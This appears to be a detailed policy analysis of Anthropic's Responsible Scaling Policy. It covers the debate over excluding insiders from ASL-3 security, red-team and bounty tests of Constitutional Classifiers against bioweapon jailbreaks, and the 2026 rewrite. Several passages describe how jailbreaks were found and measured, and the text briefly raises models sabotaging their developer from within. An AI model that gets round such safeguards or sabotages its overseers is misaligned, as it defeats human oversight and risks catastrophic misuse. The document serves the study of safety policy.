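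Still, Greenblatt's scenario requires someone to steal the model and then someone to pass it on, and a thief who took it for commercial advantage would want to keep it private. A published jailbreak spreads without either step, so Anthropic's comparison seems right, but theft can be worth preventing even if it is less likely than a jailbreak.

Greenblatt conceded much of this. He was "somewhat sympathetic" to the view that security matters less at CBRN-3, and he later called the case for the amended standard at that threshold defensible. He did not think a temporary shortfall in security for Claude Opus 4 was a big deal. He guessed that the models of the time, with no protections at all, would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year, which he did not count as an existential risk. He also noted that Anthropic had built some caution into the threshold, and that other companies had made weaker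 security commitments.

### Hacked employees

Another of Greenblatt's objections applies at both thresholds. Criminal gangs remained in scope after the amendment, and they often break into a company by taking over an employee's account and using their access. If many technical employees had access, Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against gangs without also meeting its original standard for insiders. RAND's scale partly supports him, since it puts criminal syndicates and insiders at the same level, SL3.

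But defences against hackers and defences against dishonest employees only partly overlap. Two-party control makes a single hacked account less useful, but it does less to stop an employee who can make a plausible request. A company could therefore keep out most gangs and still be vulnerable to its own engineers. Greenblatt's objection shows that Anthropic still had to guard employees' accounts, but it doesn't show that the March wording was necessary for this.

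Greenblatt also pointed out that the amendment made it harder for staff to judge the company's security. A security-minded engineer can easily ask how hard it would be to steal the weights personally. Under the March wording, an engineer who concluded that it would be easy had grounds to say that Anthropic was breaking its policy, but after the amendment Anthropic could be fully compliant even if that conclusion was right.

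### Theft at the research threshold

Greenblatt's case is stronger at AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic argued that the main danger there was a model sabotaging its developer from within. Greenblatt replied that such a model would also be fast, cheap and better than people at some narrow tasks, so it could speed up AI research substantially. He guessed that a model just over the threshold would make research about 1.5 times as fast, and thought *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of AI progress, implied it would be about twice as fast. A careless or hostile developer that obtained the weights could gain the same advantage.

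If, as Anthropic said, the threats at AI R&D-4 generally do not depend on theft, it is hard to see why the policy required ASL-3 security there at all, since that standard is defined by resistance to theft. One answer is that access controls and code reviews can also restrain a model that tries to sabotage the company. But a model doing a researcher's job would need many of a researcher's permissions, so the controls that would restrain it are largely those that would restrain an employee with access, the kind of insider Anthropic had just excluded.

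The policy did treat model theft as a serious danger at the next threshold, AI R&D-5. Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security at that threshold, which was meant to stop theft by states. The disagreement was therefore about how capable a model must be before its theft is a serious danger. Greenblatt stressed that ASL-3 security had to be good enough for every model between the two thresholds, including one just short of AI R&D-5.

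That range was wide. Version 2.2 set AI R&D-5 at two years' worth of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in a single year. It measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in method, and estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year. Two years' growth would therefore be 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold. Greenblatt thought that Anthropic might not have to go beyond ASL-3 security until AI made research about five times as fast, and that delays in measurement could postpone the change further. He would have required ASL-4 security from AI R&D-4 onwards.

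The same objection applies to some extent to weapons. Under version 2.2, ASL-3 security had to suffice until a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. A model just below that level could be far more useful to a terrorist group than one that had barely reached CBRN-3. Anthropic later dropped its promise to step up to ASL-4. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the 2026 policy commits the company to at least ASL-3 protections at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

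One could reply to Greenblatt that, whatever Anthropic does, less secure companies will build equally powerful models or someone will publish one. He answered that the policy was supposed to describe what would keep risks acceptable if every developer followed it.

The argument about AI R&D-4 did not directly apply to Claude Opus 4, but it mattered more for later models. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It replaced the policy two weeks later. The policy had let Anthropic attach different safeguards to different thresholds, so it could have avoided the problem in May 2025 by narrowing the insider rule only for CBRN-3.

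### Was Anthropic complying before the change?

Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had been breaking its own rule before changing it. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could no longer show that a model was below the threshold, possibly well before release. If Anthropic concluded before 14 May that it could no longer show this for Claude Opus 4, the stricter March wording applied to the model's weights until that date. Greenblatt saw little other reason for the amendment, so he feared that Anthropic's existing defences met the new wording but not the old. He called the timing "quite suggestive" of a breach, but did not claim to have proved one.

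He also set out how Anthropic might have complied throughout:

- It might have met the March standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep. It could also have deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage until the amendment took effect.
- A late security assessment might have found the defences inadequate, and Anthropic might have relied on temporary measures until it changed the rule. Greenblatt thought it would be bad for compliance to depend on such a late check.
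- Anthropic might not have decided that the model needed ASL-3 until after 14 May. That would put the decision within eight days of the release. Greenblatt hoped this was not the explanation, and wrote that delaying tests until a company had lowered its standard would be especially bad.

The policy leaves room for two more possibilities. First, if ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to "act promptly" to reduce the risk, so a brief gap was not necessarily a breach. Second, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer could decide what an unintentionally ambiguous passage meant, with a clarification to follow in the next update. They might have believed that Anthropic's promise in the March footnote to mitigate "most" insider risk never covered employees with access to the weights. But the changelog describes the amendment as excluding people, not as clarifying who was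 already excluded, which fits that explanation poorly.

Internal records could settle the matter. The date when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made their decision about the model would show whether the March wording ever applied to it. The internal report on the security safeguards should show which wording the staff used to assess them. If the two executives approved interim measures, there should also be a record of the plan, because they had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

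Anthropic has not published any of these records, and its activation report gives no date for the decision. Anthropic promised in the policy to provide periodic information about internal reports of possible non-compliance, and in October 2024 it disclosed several lapses in its capability testing. As of 26 May 2026, its public log of policy updates contains no similar disclosure about ASL-3 security. This is only weak evidence of compliance, because the executives might have had no breach to report if they had resolved the problem by interpreting the rule in their own favour.

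### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a personal account published in February 2026, he wrote that people at the company had disagreed about what ASL-3 security required.

Some believed the standard required that even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights be unable to steal them. Karnofsky considered this ambitious but "an unrealistic goal for the amount of time we ended up having". Others believed the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky considered this version achievable but not very ambitious. He thought Anthropic probably met it even without its limits on how fast data could leave secure systems, which had been a main focus of its ASL-3 security work.

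The stricter reading is close to the March wording, which covered an engineer who stole the weights for money. But the March footnote required Anthropic only to mitigate most insider risk, not to make theft impossible. Karnofsky's account therefore makes it more plausible, but doesn't establish, that the company would have failed the March standard.

It is also limited as evidence of motive. Karnofsky did not say that feasibility was the reason for the amendment, or when the disagreement among staff arose. He had been pressing for a broader rewrite since February 2025 because he thought rigid commitments could work against safety. Anthropic may have believed both that the protection was unrealistic and that the risk did not justify it. Greenblatt himself accepted that strong security could slow research, for example if a randomly chosen colleague had to inspect all the code that anyone ran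 on the weights.

In May 2025, however, Anthropic gave the public only the argument about risk. It raised the difficulty of protection later, in its February 2026 risk report, where it kept sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers out of scope because stopping them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

Anthropic promised in 2025 to improve its protections against these insiders. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), recounts that as of August 2026 the company still excluded them from scope and said that no frontier developer, itself included, met the bar for stopping such attackers.

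### Are cloud companies' employees insiders?

Greenblatt had asked how many Anthropic employees the new rule excluded. In November 2025, a second dispute raised the possibility that it also excluded employees of other companies. Anthropic offers Claude directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, and it had just announced that Microsoft would host Claude too. Copies of the weights are therefore stored in data centres that Anthropic does not run.

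Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) that this arrangement probably broke the policy. Version 2.2 lists "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand, and makes no exception for the companies that host Claude. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered such a team to take the weights, the team would have physical access to the machines. He did not believe that Anthropic was highly protected against such an attack.

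The policy excludes roughly ten non-state groups for their state-level resources and novel attacks. Habryka rejected the idea that the cloud companies might be among them, because a company could attack machines in its own data centres without a state's backing or a novel method. And if Amazon and Google counted, so many other organisations would qualify that the total could hardly stay near ten.

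Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He guessed there was a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year. He compared the potential scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. He also didn't think Anthropic was especially reckless to use the cloud companies. He had long considered its security commitments unrealistically ambitious, and he objected because the company was not doing what it had promised.

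Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, with no exceptions for the cloud. He declined to discuss particular partners. This matched the activation report, in which Anthropic required partners to have equivalent controls, including protections against insider threats. Habryka asked whether Clinton was confident that a partner could not extract the weights even with its executives' support. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that the May amendment had dealt with the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders.

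Karnofsky made the same argument in the public discussion. He considered people at a cloud company who had authorised access to be insiders, so the amendment had put the threat out of scope. He also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve it unless AI became far more capable. He described his argument as separate from Clinton's point about security at the partners. Anthropic could indeed apply its full ASL-3 protections in the cloud without promising that those protections would stop a partner's own executives.

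### What "insider" means

Version 2.2 defines basic and sophisticated insiders but does not specify who counts as an insider. Habryka took the word to mean people who work for Anthropic, and several features of the text support this reading. The footnote qualifies the phrase "internal employees", and the policy deals with partners' environments under a separate heading. Anthropic also justified the exclusion by citing the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". If insiders include the staff of cloud companies, Anthropic never explained why it was safe to exclude them.

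Karnofsky thought he was following normal usage in the security field. He cited the US cybersecurity agency CISA, whose explanation of insider threats seemed to him to support a broader meaning. He also thought it practical to group together everyone with authorised access, because they pose similar problems for a defender whoever employs them. Habryka had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and was confident that Karnofsky's reading was unusual. A search of RAND's 2024 report, mentioned in the discussion, was inconclusive. RAND gave company employees as an example of an insider threat, which implies that there are others, but almost everywhere else it mentioned only employees.

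Habryka and the people he had asked thought that the definition of a sophisticated insider covered about 50 to 100 people. On what Habryka understood to be Karnofsky's reading, it covered about 2,000 to 3,000, so Anthropic would have excluded 20 to 60 times as many potential thieves. Karnofsky disputed the larger figure. He did not believe that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights, and he expected there to be more insiders at Anthropic than outside it.

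Habryka pointed out that the footnote refers to access to systems that process the weights and does not mention authorised access to the weights themselves. He took this to include anyone who could walk up to the machines or log in to them. Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights. He was not sure why the footnote was worded differently, even after asking around.

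This clarification changed who was excluded. Suppose two people at a cloud company each try to steal the weights for a corporate espionage team. One is a technician who can reach the machines but has no permission to access the weights, and the other is an engineer who has that permission.

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Technician | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Only people at Anthropic | In scope | In scope |
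| Anyone with access to systems that process weights, including partners' staff | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights, including partners' staff | In scope | Out of scope |

Karnofsky's clarified position, in the last row, narrows the exclusion but revives Habryka's original complaint, because Anthropic would have to be highly protected against the technician. Karnofsky replied that, as far as he knew, it was protected to that degree. He added that this was not his decision and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought this level of protection unlikely, and estimated that the exclusion still covered hundreds, or perhaps only tens, of people with opportunity and motive. By then they disagreed about how well the partners' data centres were protected, which nobody outside the companies could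 check.

Habryka proposed three ways to fix the policy. His first choice was an explicit exception for the major cloud companies. Failing that, Anthropic could replace the word "insider" or at least define it. Karnofsky promised to argue for a clarification or revision in the next version.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still described ASL-3 security as protection against corporate espionage and listed Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms among the places where it offered Claude Opus 4.6. It again defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process model weights, but did not say whether an insider had to work for Anthropic.

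## How was the standard against misuse turned into something that could be tested?

In May 2025, Anthropic edited its policy to narrow the security standard but left the wording of the deployment standard unchanged. Its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 therefore had to be "robust to persistent attempts" to misuse the model for weapons. Before anyone could test this, Anthropic had to decide which attempts mattered and how much resistance was enough.

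### Seven criteria and no pass mark

Version 2.2 of the policy listed seven criteria for the deployment standard, and in its activation report Anthropic matched each of them to measures it had taken.

| Criterion | What Anthropic had to show | Main measures in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | It has mapped the ways someone could misuse the system catastrophically | Consultations with biosecurity experts |
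| Defence in depth | Each layer can catch attempts that got past an earlier one | Classifiers, later monitoring, a bug bounty |
| Red-teaming | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | Attacks by outside and in-house testers |
| Rapid remediation | It finds and fixes jailbreaks before they add much to the danger | Retraining the classifiers on new jailbreaks |
| Monitoring | It has specified in advance what evidence would show acceptable risk | Monitoring, bounty reports, searches of online forums |
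| Trusted users | Users with looser protections face equivalent controls | Vetting of organisations |
| Partners' environments | The criteria also hold where another company hosts the model | The same classifiers and access rules everywhere |

As in version 2.0, a footnote left open the hours of testing, the level of access and the pass mark. The red-teaming criterion was whether attackers with "realistic" resources were "highly unlikely" to "consistently" obtain information that "greatly" increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. The policy did not specify, for example, whether a system failed if a tester needed 40 hours to get answers to six of eight dangerous questions. Version 2.2 left these judgments to Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year.

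The footnote sensibly tied any pass mark to how quickly the company fixes jailbreaks. A jailbreak that takes a week to find matters much less if it is fixed the next day than if it stays open for months. This is a reason not to judge red-teaming in isolation, but Anthropic could still have set a limit for the whole system, such as the number of days a year on which a working jailbreak may be publicly available.

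### Narrowing the target

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interpreted the standard as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm. Anthropic argued that it could not derive a numerical target for its defences because nobody could put reliable numbers on the risk of AI-assisted weapons. It rejected as disproportionate stricter readings that would have required it to block every path or never fail. It also pointed out that the policy's own rules on monitoring and repair assume that some attacks will succeed.

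In the path to misuse that Anthropic considered most likely, a novice needs help over weeks or months and asks dozens of questions. Because the model is trained to refuse, that person would need a universal jailbreak that left the answers detailed and correct. Anthropic therefore concentrated on making such jailbreaks rare. It gave less weight to the possibility that someone could get a usable plan in one short session, though it said it was unsure about this.

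This interpretation made testing practical because Anthropic could give attackers a fixed set of dangerous questions, count how many they got answered using a single strategy, and compare the answers with those the same model gave without safeguards.

At first, Anthropic also limited the classifiers to biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well. Anthropic later said it chose this focus because of the potential consequences of a biological attack. In its February 2026 risk report, it added that it would probably take many chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities a chance to notice. The model's ordinary training to refuse still applied to the other weapons. These priorities are reasonable, but someone who read only the policy would have expected the stronger protections to cover chemical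 weapons too.

### The classifiers and the measures around them

The main defence is a set of Constitutional Classifiers, language models that Anthropic trains to recognise dangerous exchanges. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and prohibited content. A model then writes many example requests and answers for each category, and the classifiers learn from these. In the original design, one classifier reads the user's request and another reads the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway. To cover a new danger, staff can amend the list and generate new examples.

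Anthropic added several other measures in case a jailbreak got past the classifiers. Slower, more accurate systems examined conversations afterwards (offline monitoring). A bug bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, and contractors searched forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials. When Anthropic learned of a jailbreak, it could use a model to write many variations on it and retrain the classifiers on them. Organisations with a legitimate need, such as biology companies, could apply for exemptions from the classifiers.

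### The evidence before release

The first large test took place before Anthropic had a model that needed ASL-3 protections. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a single strategy that would get ten dangerous questions answered. About 183 of those invited took an active part. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports, but no report contained a strategy that got all ten questions answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

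The prototype also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude's public website, so no company could have sold it. Sharma and colleagues then built a lighter version and tested it on automatically generated attacks about chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 percent to less than 5 percent. This version refused only an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic and used 23.7 percent more computation. But the human attackers had spent their thousands of hours on the prototype, not on this version.

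Anthropic next held a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. In its deployment report, Anthropic said that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and four did so on all eight. Those four each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, with an average of 50. Universal jailbreaks were therefore possible, but even skilled people needed about a working week to find one.

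Neither exercise tested the classifiers that guarded Claude Opus 4, which were smaller, produced fewer false alarms and dealt with biology. Anthropic tested these classifiers partly by replaying known attacks. They blocked 99.7 percent of 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions. On attacks recorded in an earlier bounty, they scored 98.3 percent, compared with 93.1 percent for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of testing. Such replays show that a classifier still handles old attacks as well as before, but a determined attacker will try new ones. Human testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks before release, and Anthropic reported that it had fixes for all of them.

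Anthropic also tested how useful a successful jailbreak would be. In a trial, 24 people with science backgrounds but no biology experience tried to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. One group had only the internet, another had an unguarded model, and the third had the guarded model and an expert's working jailbreak. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group, apparently because the jailbreak made the model's answers worse. With eight people in each group, however, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that all jailbreaks make answers worse.

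To test rapid repair, Anthropic sorted about 16,000 recorded attack prompts by date and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, though deploying a new classifier could take days. The repair also raised the share of questions wrongly blocked on one advanced biology test from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

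On this basis, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. This forecast was the closest it came to setting a pass mark, but Anthropic promised only to "consider costly remediations as needed" if the forecast proved badly wrong.

### Results in use

The forecast turned out to be cautious. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025. Testers had found some privately, though, and these took longer to fix than the company had hoped, although it did not say how long. This weakens its case for not setting a pass mark for red-teaming in the deployment standard, which rested partly on the speed of repair.

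Anthropic had also changed the system, giving offline monitoring a lower priority because the results were not "actionable enough". The top bounty had risen to $45,000, and more than 100 people a month were taking part. One life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and the classifiers were not required for government users with security clearances on classified networks. Other exemptions covered a few hundred people.

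*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed published comparison of the successor classifiers. It counts "high-risk" jailbreaks, which got more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Compute use is relative to the older pair of classifiers.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attack queries | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
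|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The production system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, saves money by using a simple detector to monitor signals the model already generates. The detector sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a full classifier. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak for it. Attackers had found four for the older pair, after 27 hours on average.

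The savings are clear, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the table suggests. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four high-risk jailbreaks. If the queries were independent, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of seeing one or none at that rate. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the rewards between some of the rounds. The bounty found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in the third row, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort, so a bounty that finds nothing may not have attracted the best attackers.

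### Did the policy cause the investment?

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had reached a level of robustness it would not have achieved without "something very much like the RSP". Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. He thought its effect on the rest of the company was just as important. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the product and keep them cheap to run, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions had been blocked, and partners had to run the same protections. The policy gave all these people, who had other priorities, a common goal that the leadership had publicly endorsed.

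Karnofsky had a part in the policy, so he is not a neutral witness. But Sharma and colleagues also described their research at the time as part of Anthropic's commitments under it. It is less clear that the money and attention were well spent. Karnofsky was "pretty uncertain" that the goal deserved all the effort it received, and conceded that the researchers might have done something more valuable instead. He also asked whether strong protection on a few topics is better than moderate protection on many.

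One commenter on his post disputed that the result was a success, guessing that about ten hours of work would jailbreak any model, a trivial delay for anyone seriously trying to build a biological weapon. The commenter admitted spending only about five hours on the question. The published tests point to a few times more work than the commenter guessed, by people much better at jailbreaking than the novices Anthropic had in mind. But even 50 hours is a small part of a project that lasts months. The protection therefore depends heavily on novices being unable to find a jailbreak themselves, and on Anthropic closing the ones others find before they spread.

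Anthropic could instead have required a list of specific controls. Its non-binding plan of October 2024 had already named access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring and rapid repair, so a list written seven months ahead would have contained most of the right parts. It would also have tied the company to offline monitoring, which it later found to be of little use. The greater weakness of a list is that a company could comply by installing a weak classifier. The outcome standard gave staff a reason to keep attacking their own system and left them free to replace it with one that costs a small fraction as much to run.

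The outcome standard also let Anthropic decide how much to demand of itself. Version 1.0 required expert red-teaming on several topics, which the 2025 system would have struggled to pass because the system covered only biology and testers had found ways past it. Anthropic could have kept the outcome standard and added a minimum amount of expert testing, which it would have easily exceeded, and a maximum time for repairs, which might have been harder to meet.

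### The first classifiers as a minimum

In version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep its classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". It may change the details but must report noteworthy changes, generally in its regular risk reports.

The new wording improves on "robust to persistent attempts" because it names something that exists and that testers can attack. "Initial" presumably refers to the classifiers activated in May 2025, not to the research prototype that refused 44 percent of traffic. But Anthropic did not say how to measure robustness, and different measures can give different results. For instance, attackers found high-risk jailbreaks at the same rate per query against the two-stage system as against the single classifier, but they took less time to find them against the two-stage system.

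Attackers also improve, so results from 2025 are a poor baseline for a system under attack in 2027. If the new system does worse, its classifiers might be weaker or the attackers might be better. A fair test would have the same people attack the old and new classifiers during the same period, with both sets protecting the same model. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it generally runs a dedicated bounty before making significant changes to its classifiers. Such a bounty provides most of what the test needs, but the policy does not require the company to include the old classifiers or publish the results.

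Even a system that passes this test may protect less as models improve. Anthropic's researchers count an answer as harmful if it has at least half the detail of an unguarded model's, and half the detail of a stronger model's answer may be enough to do real damage. Jailbreaks can also reduce a model's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues found that two jailbreaks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test from 74 percent to 32 and 49 percent, but a more capable model could lose as much and still be useful to a weapon-maker. A minimum fixed to the classifiers of 2025 does not rise as models improve.

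Even robust classifiers can block misuse only in the traffic they examine. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to the company's August 2026 risk report, the classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. In February 2026, during this gap, Anthropic described regular checks that the classifiers blocked the same test prompts on its own service and on Amazon's and Google's.

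## What became of the safeguards promised for more capable models?

In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) described ASL-2 and ASL-3 and left the higher levels for later. It thought that safeguards written that early for much more capable models "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". It promised instead to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and so on for each later level, so that it would always have rules ready for its next model.

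Anthropic was inconsistent about how much of ASL-4 had to be ready. The detailed passages of the policy mention only the dangerous capabilities and the tests that would give early warning of them. But the announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, said the ASL-4 measures themselves were not yet written and committed the company to writing them before it reached ASL-3.

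The safeguards for more capable models needed the longest preparation. In an early sketch, Anthropic guessed that ASL-4 would require better security than even the best-protected technology companies had, secure rooms like those intelligence agencies use, and outside audits. It expected the security work to need new research and "multiple years of advance planning", which is hard to do before the standard is written.

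### The March 2025 change

Anthropic withdrew the promise in version 2.1 of the policy, which took effect on 31 March 2025. It explained in the changelog that defining the next level's tests in advance would add needless complexity, because dangerous capabilities do not come grouped in discrete levels. It committed instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic announced the new commitment on its public page about the policy but did not mention there the one it replaced.

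In the same version, Anthropic added the capability thresholds CBRN-4, for helping state weapons programmes, and AI R&D-5, for dramatically speeding up AI progress, but it did not define the safeguards for either. It expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 deployment and security standards, which it planned to explain in "a future update". For AI R&D-5 it required at least ASL-4 security, which it described only as protection against theft by states.

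Anthropic still promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before it trained or deployed any model that reached it. It could postpone describing the ASL-4 safeguards, but it could not train a model that needed them until it had done so.

On 22 May 2025, the day Anthropic activated ASL-3, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported the withdrawn promise in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* and pointed out that ASL-4 was still undefined. A company spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and referred to the October 2024 rewrite, which had changed what the levels meant. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the 2023 promise had also covered warning-sign tests, which the current policy did not set out.

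Anthropic was right about the thresholds, and they were enough for it to decide that Claude Opus 4 did not require ASL-4. A company can establish that a model falls short of CBRN-4 without knowing which safeguards CBRN-4 would require. But it cannot start building those safeguards until it knows what they are, and the early promise would have been most useful for starting that work.

Lovely also asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, saying that the board had to approve changes. Lovely later added that a marked-up comparison linked from Anthropic's website discussed the change, and a reader noted that the changelog did too. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the change, though in places where few people would look. It withdrew the commitment seven weeks before it activated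 ASL-3, so the commitment was no longer in force when Anthropic would have had to meet it.

### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic never issued the promised update. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the whole scheme with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new policy kept "ASL-3" as a name for protections Anthropic already had but dropped the higher levels. For more capable models, it called for safety arguments instead.

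Anthropic also separated its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. It promised to promote the recommendations but said it could not commit to following them unilaterally, arguing that if a careful developer held back alone, careless ones might take the lead.

| Threshold in version 3.0 | Old requirement (version 2.2) | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
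|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make non-novel chemical or biological weapons (was CBRN-3) | ASL-3 deployment and security standards | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument about individuals and small teams |
| Helping expert teams make novel weapons (was CBRN-4) | ASL-4 deployment and security standards expected, but undefined | ASL-3-strength protections for more kinds of use; advice to policymakers | A strong argument about well-resourced attackers; security near RAND SL4 |
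| Opportunities for high-stakes sabotage by the model (partly replaces AI R&D-4) | ASL-3 security; a written case about misaligned goals | Published accounts of capabilities, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that the model will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automating research in key fields (was AI R&D-5) | At least ASL-4 security, to stop theft by states; a written case expected | Security research, logging, alignment assessments, red-teaming, externally reviewed reports | A strong argument about top states, insiders and the model itself; security near SL4 |

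Anthropic's plan for non-novel weapons is close to its old requirement. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, stressed that the company had not lowered any protection already in place. But Anthropic recommends surprisingly modest security to the industry. The only theft precautions it lists are against "opportunistic theft", and stopping opportunistic attackers was the aim of ASL-2 under version 2.1. A developer might therefore follow the recommendation with weaker security than Anthropic already has, if it could still make the argument. Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explanation. GovAI guessed that the company now thinks these weapons are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

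For novel weapons, Anthropic had expected to need a higher standard and now plans to extend the existing one to more topics. Broader classifiers will catch more kinds of request, but they won't necessarily hold out longer against a skilled team, which is the threat here. The recommendation does address that threat, since it sets the goal that even well-staffed attackers be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably.

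The threshold is also higher. Under version 2.1, a model could reach CBRN-4 by substantially speeding up a state's existing weapons work. Version 3.0 requires that the weapons have the potential to do far more damage than COVID-19. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called this "a super high threshold" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

**Sabotage.** The old threshold, AI R&D-4, depended on whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. The new one depends partly on whether people rely heavily on the model and give it wide access to sensitive systems. A developer can therefore cross this threshold by giving a model more permissions, without making it more capable.

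Neither the plan nor the recommendation in this row mentions theft. That fits Anthropic's May 2025 argument that the danger at AI R&D-4 was sabotage from within, although ASL-3 security remains in place under the weapons rows. Anthropic had also promised a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. It now promises to describe the level of risk, whatever it is, in Risk Reports published every three to six months.

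The threshold for automated research is the same as the one for AI R&D-5, but Anthropic no longer promises security that would stop states. It now plans projects that include "moonshot" research into unconventional defences and in-house red-teaming meant to find jailbreaks better than all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic could complete all of these projects and a foreign intelligence agency could still steal the model's weights.

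The recommendation is much more demanding. Developers should argue that neither using the product nor stealing the weights would make even users backed by the most powerful states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thought this would probably require security near SL4. But RAND reserved SL5 for targets that are top priorities of the strongest states, and the weights of a model that could automate AI research might well be one. Anthropic partly allowed for this by tying the required level to the strongest attackers outside any credible industry-wide safety regime.

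### Insiders with the highest access

The same row again covers the employees whom Anthropic excluded from its security standard in May 2025. It recommends that developers ensure that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe. The controls should restrict everyone, including the chief executive and the engineers with the most access.

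This is stricter than even the footnote of March 2025. Besides theft, it covers employees who misuse internal tools that have fewer restrictions than the public product, or who secretly modify a model. But it is only a recommendation, and it applies only at the highest threshold. Anthropic's own plan is to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". Such a system would probably deter some insiders and catch others, though perhaps only after they had taken the weights.

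Anthropic described state-level security in more detail after it had stopped promising to provide it. Version 2.2 described ASL-4 security only with a phrase about states. Version 3.0 gives a RAND security level and identifies the most dangerous insiders by their position in the company. This suggests that Anthropic knew enough to write a more specific security standard for ASL-4.

### Goals in place of requirements

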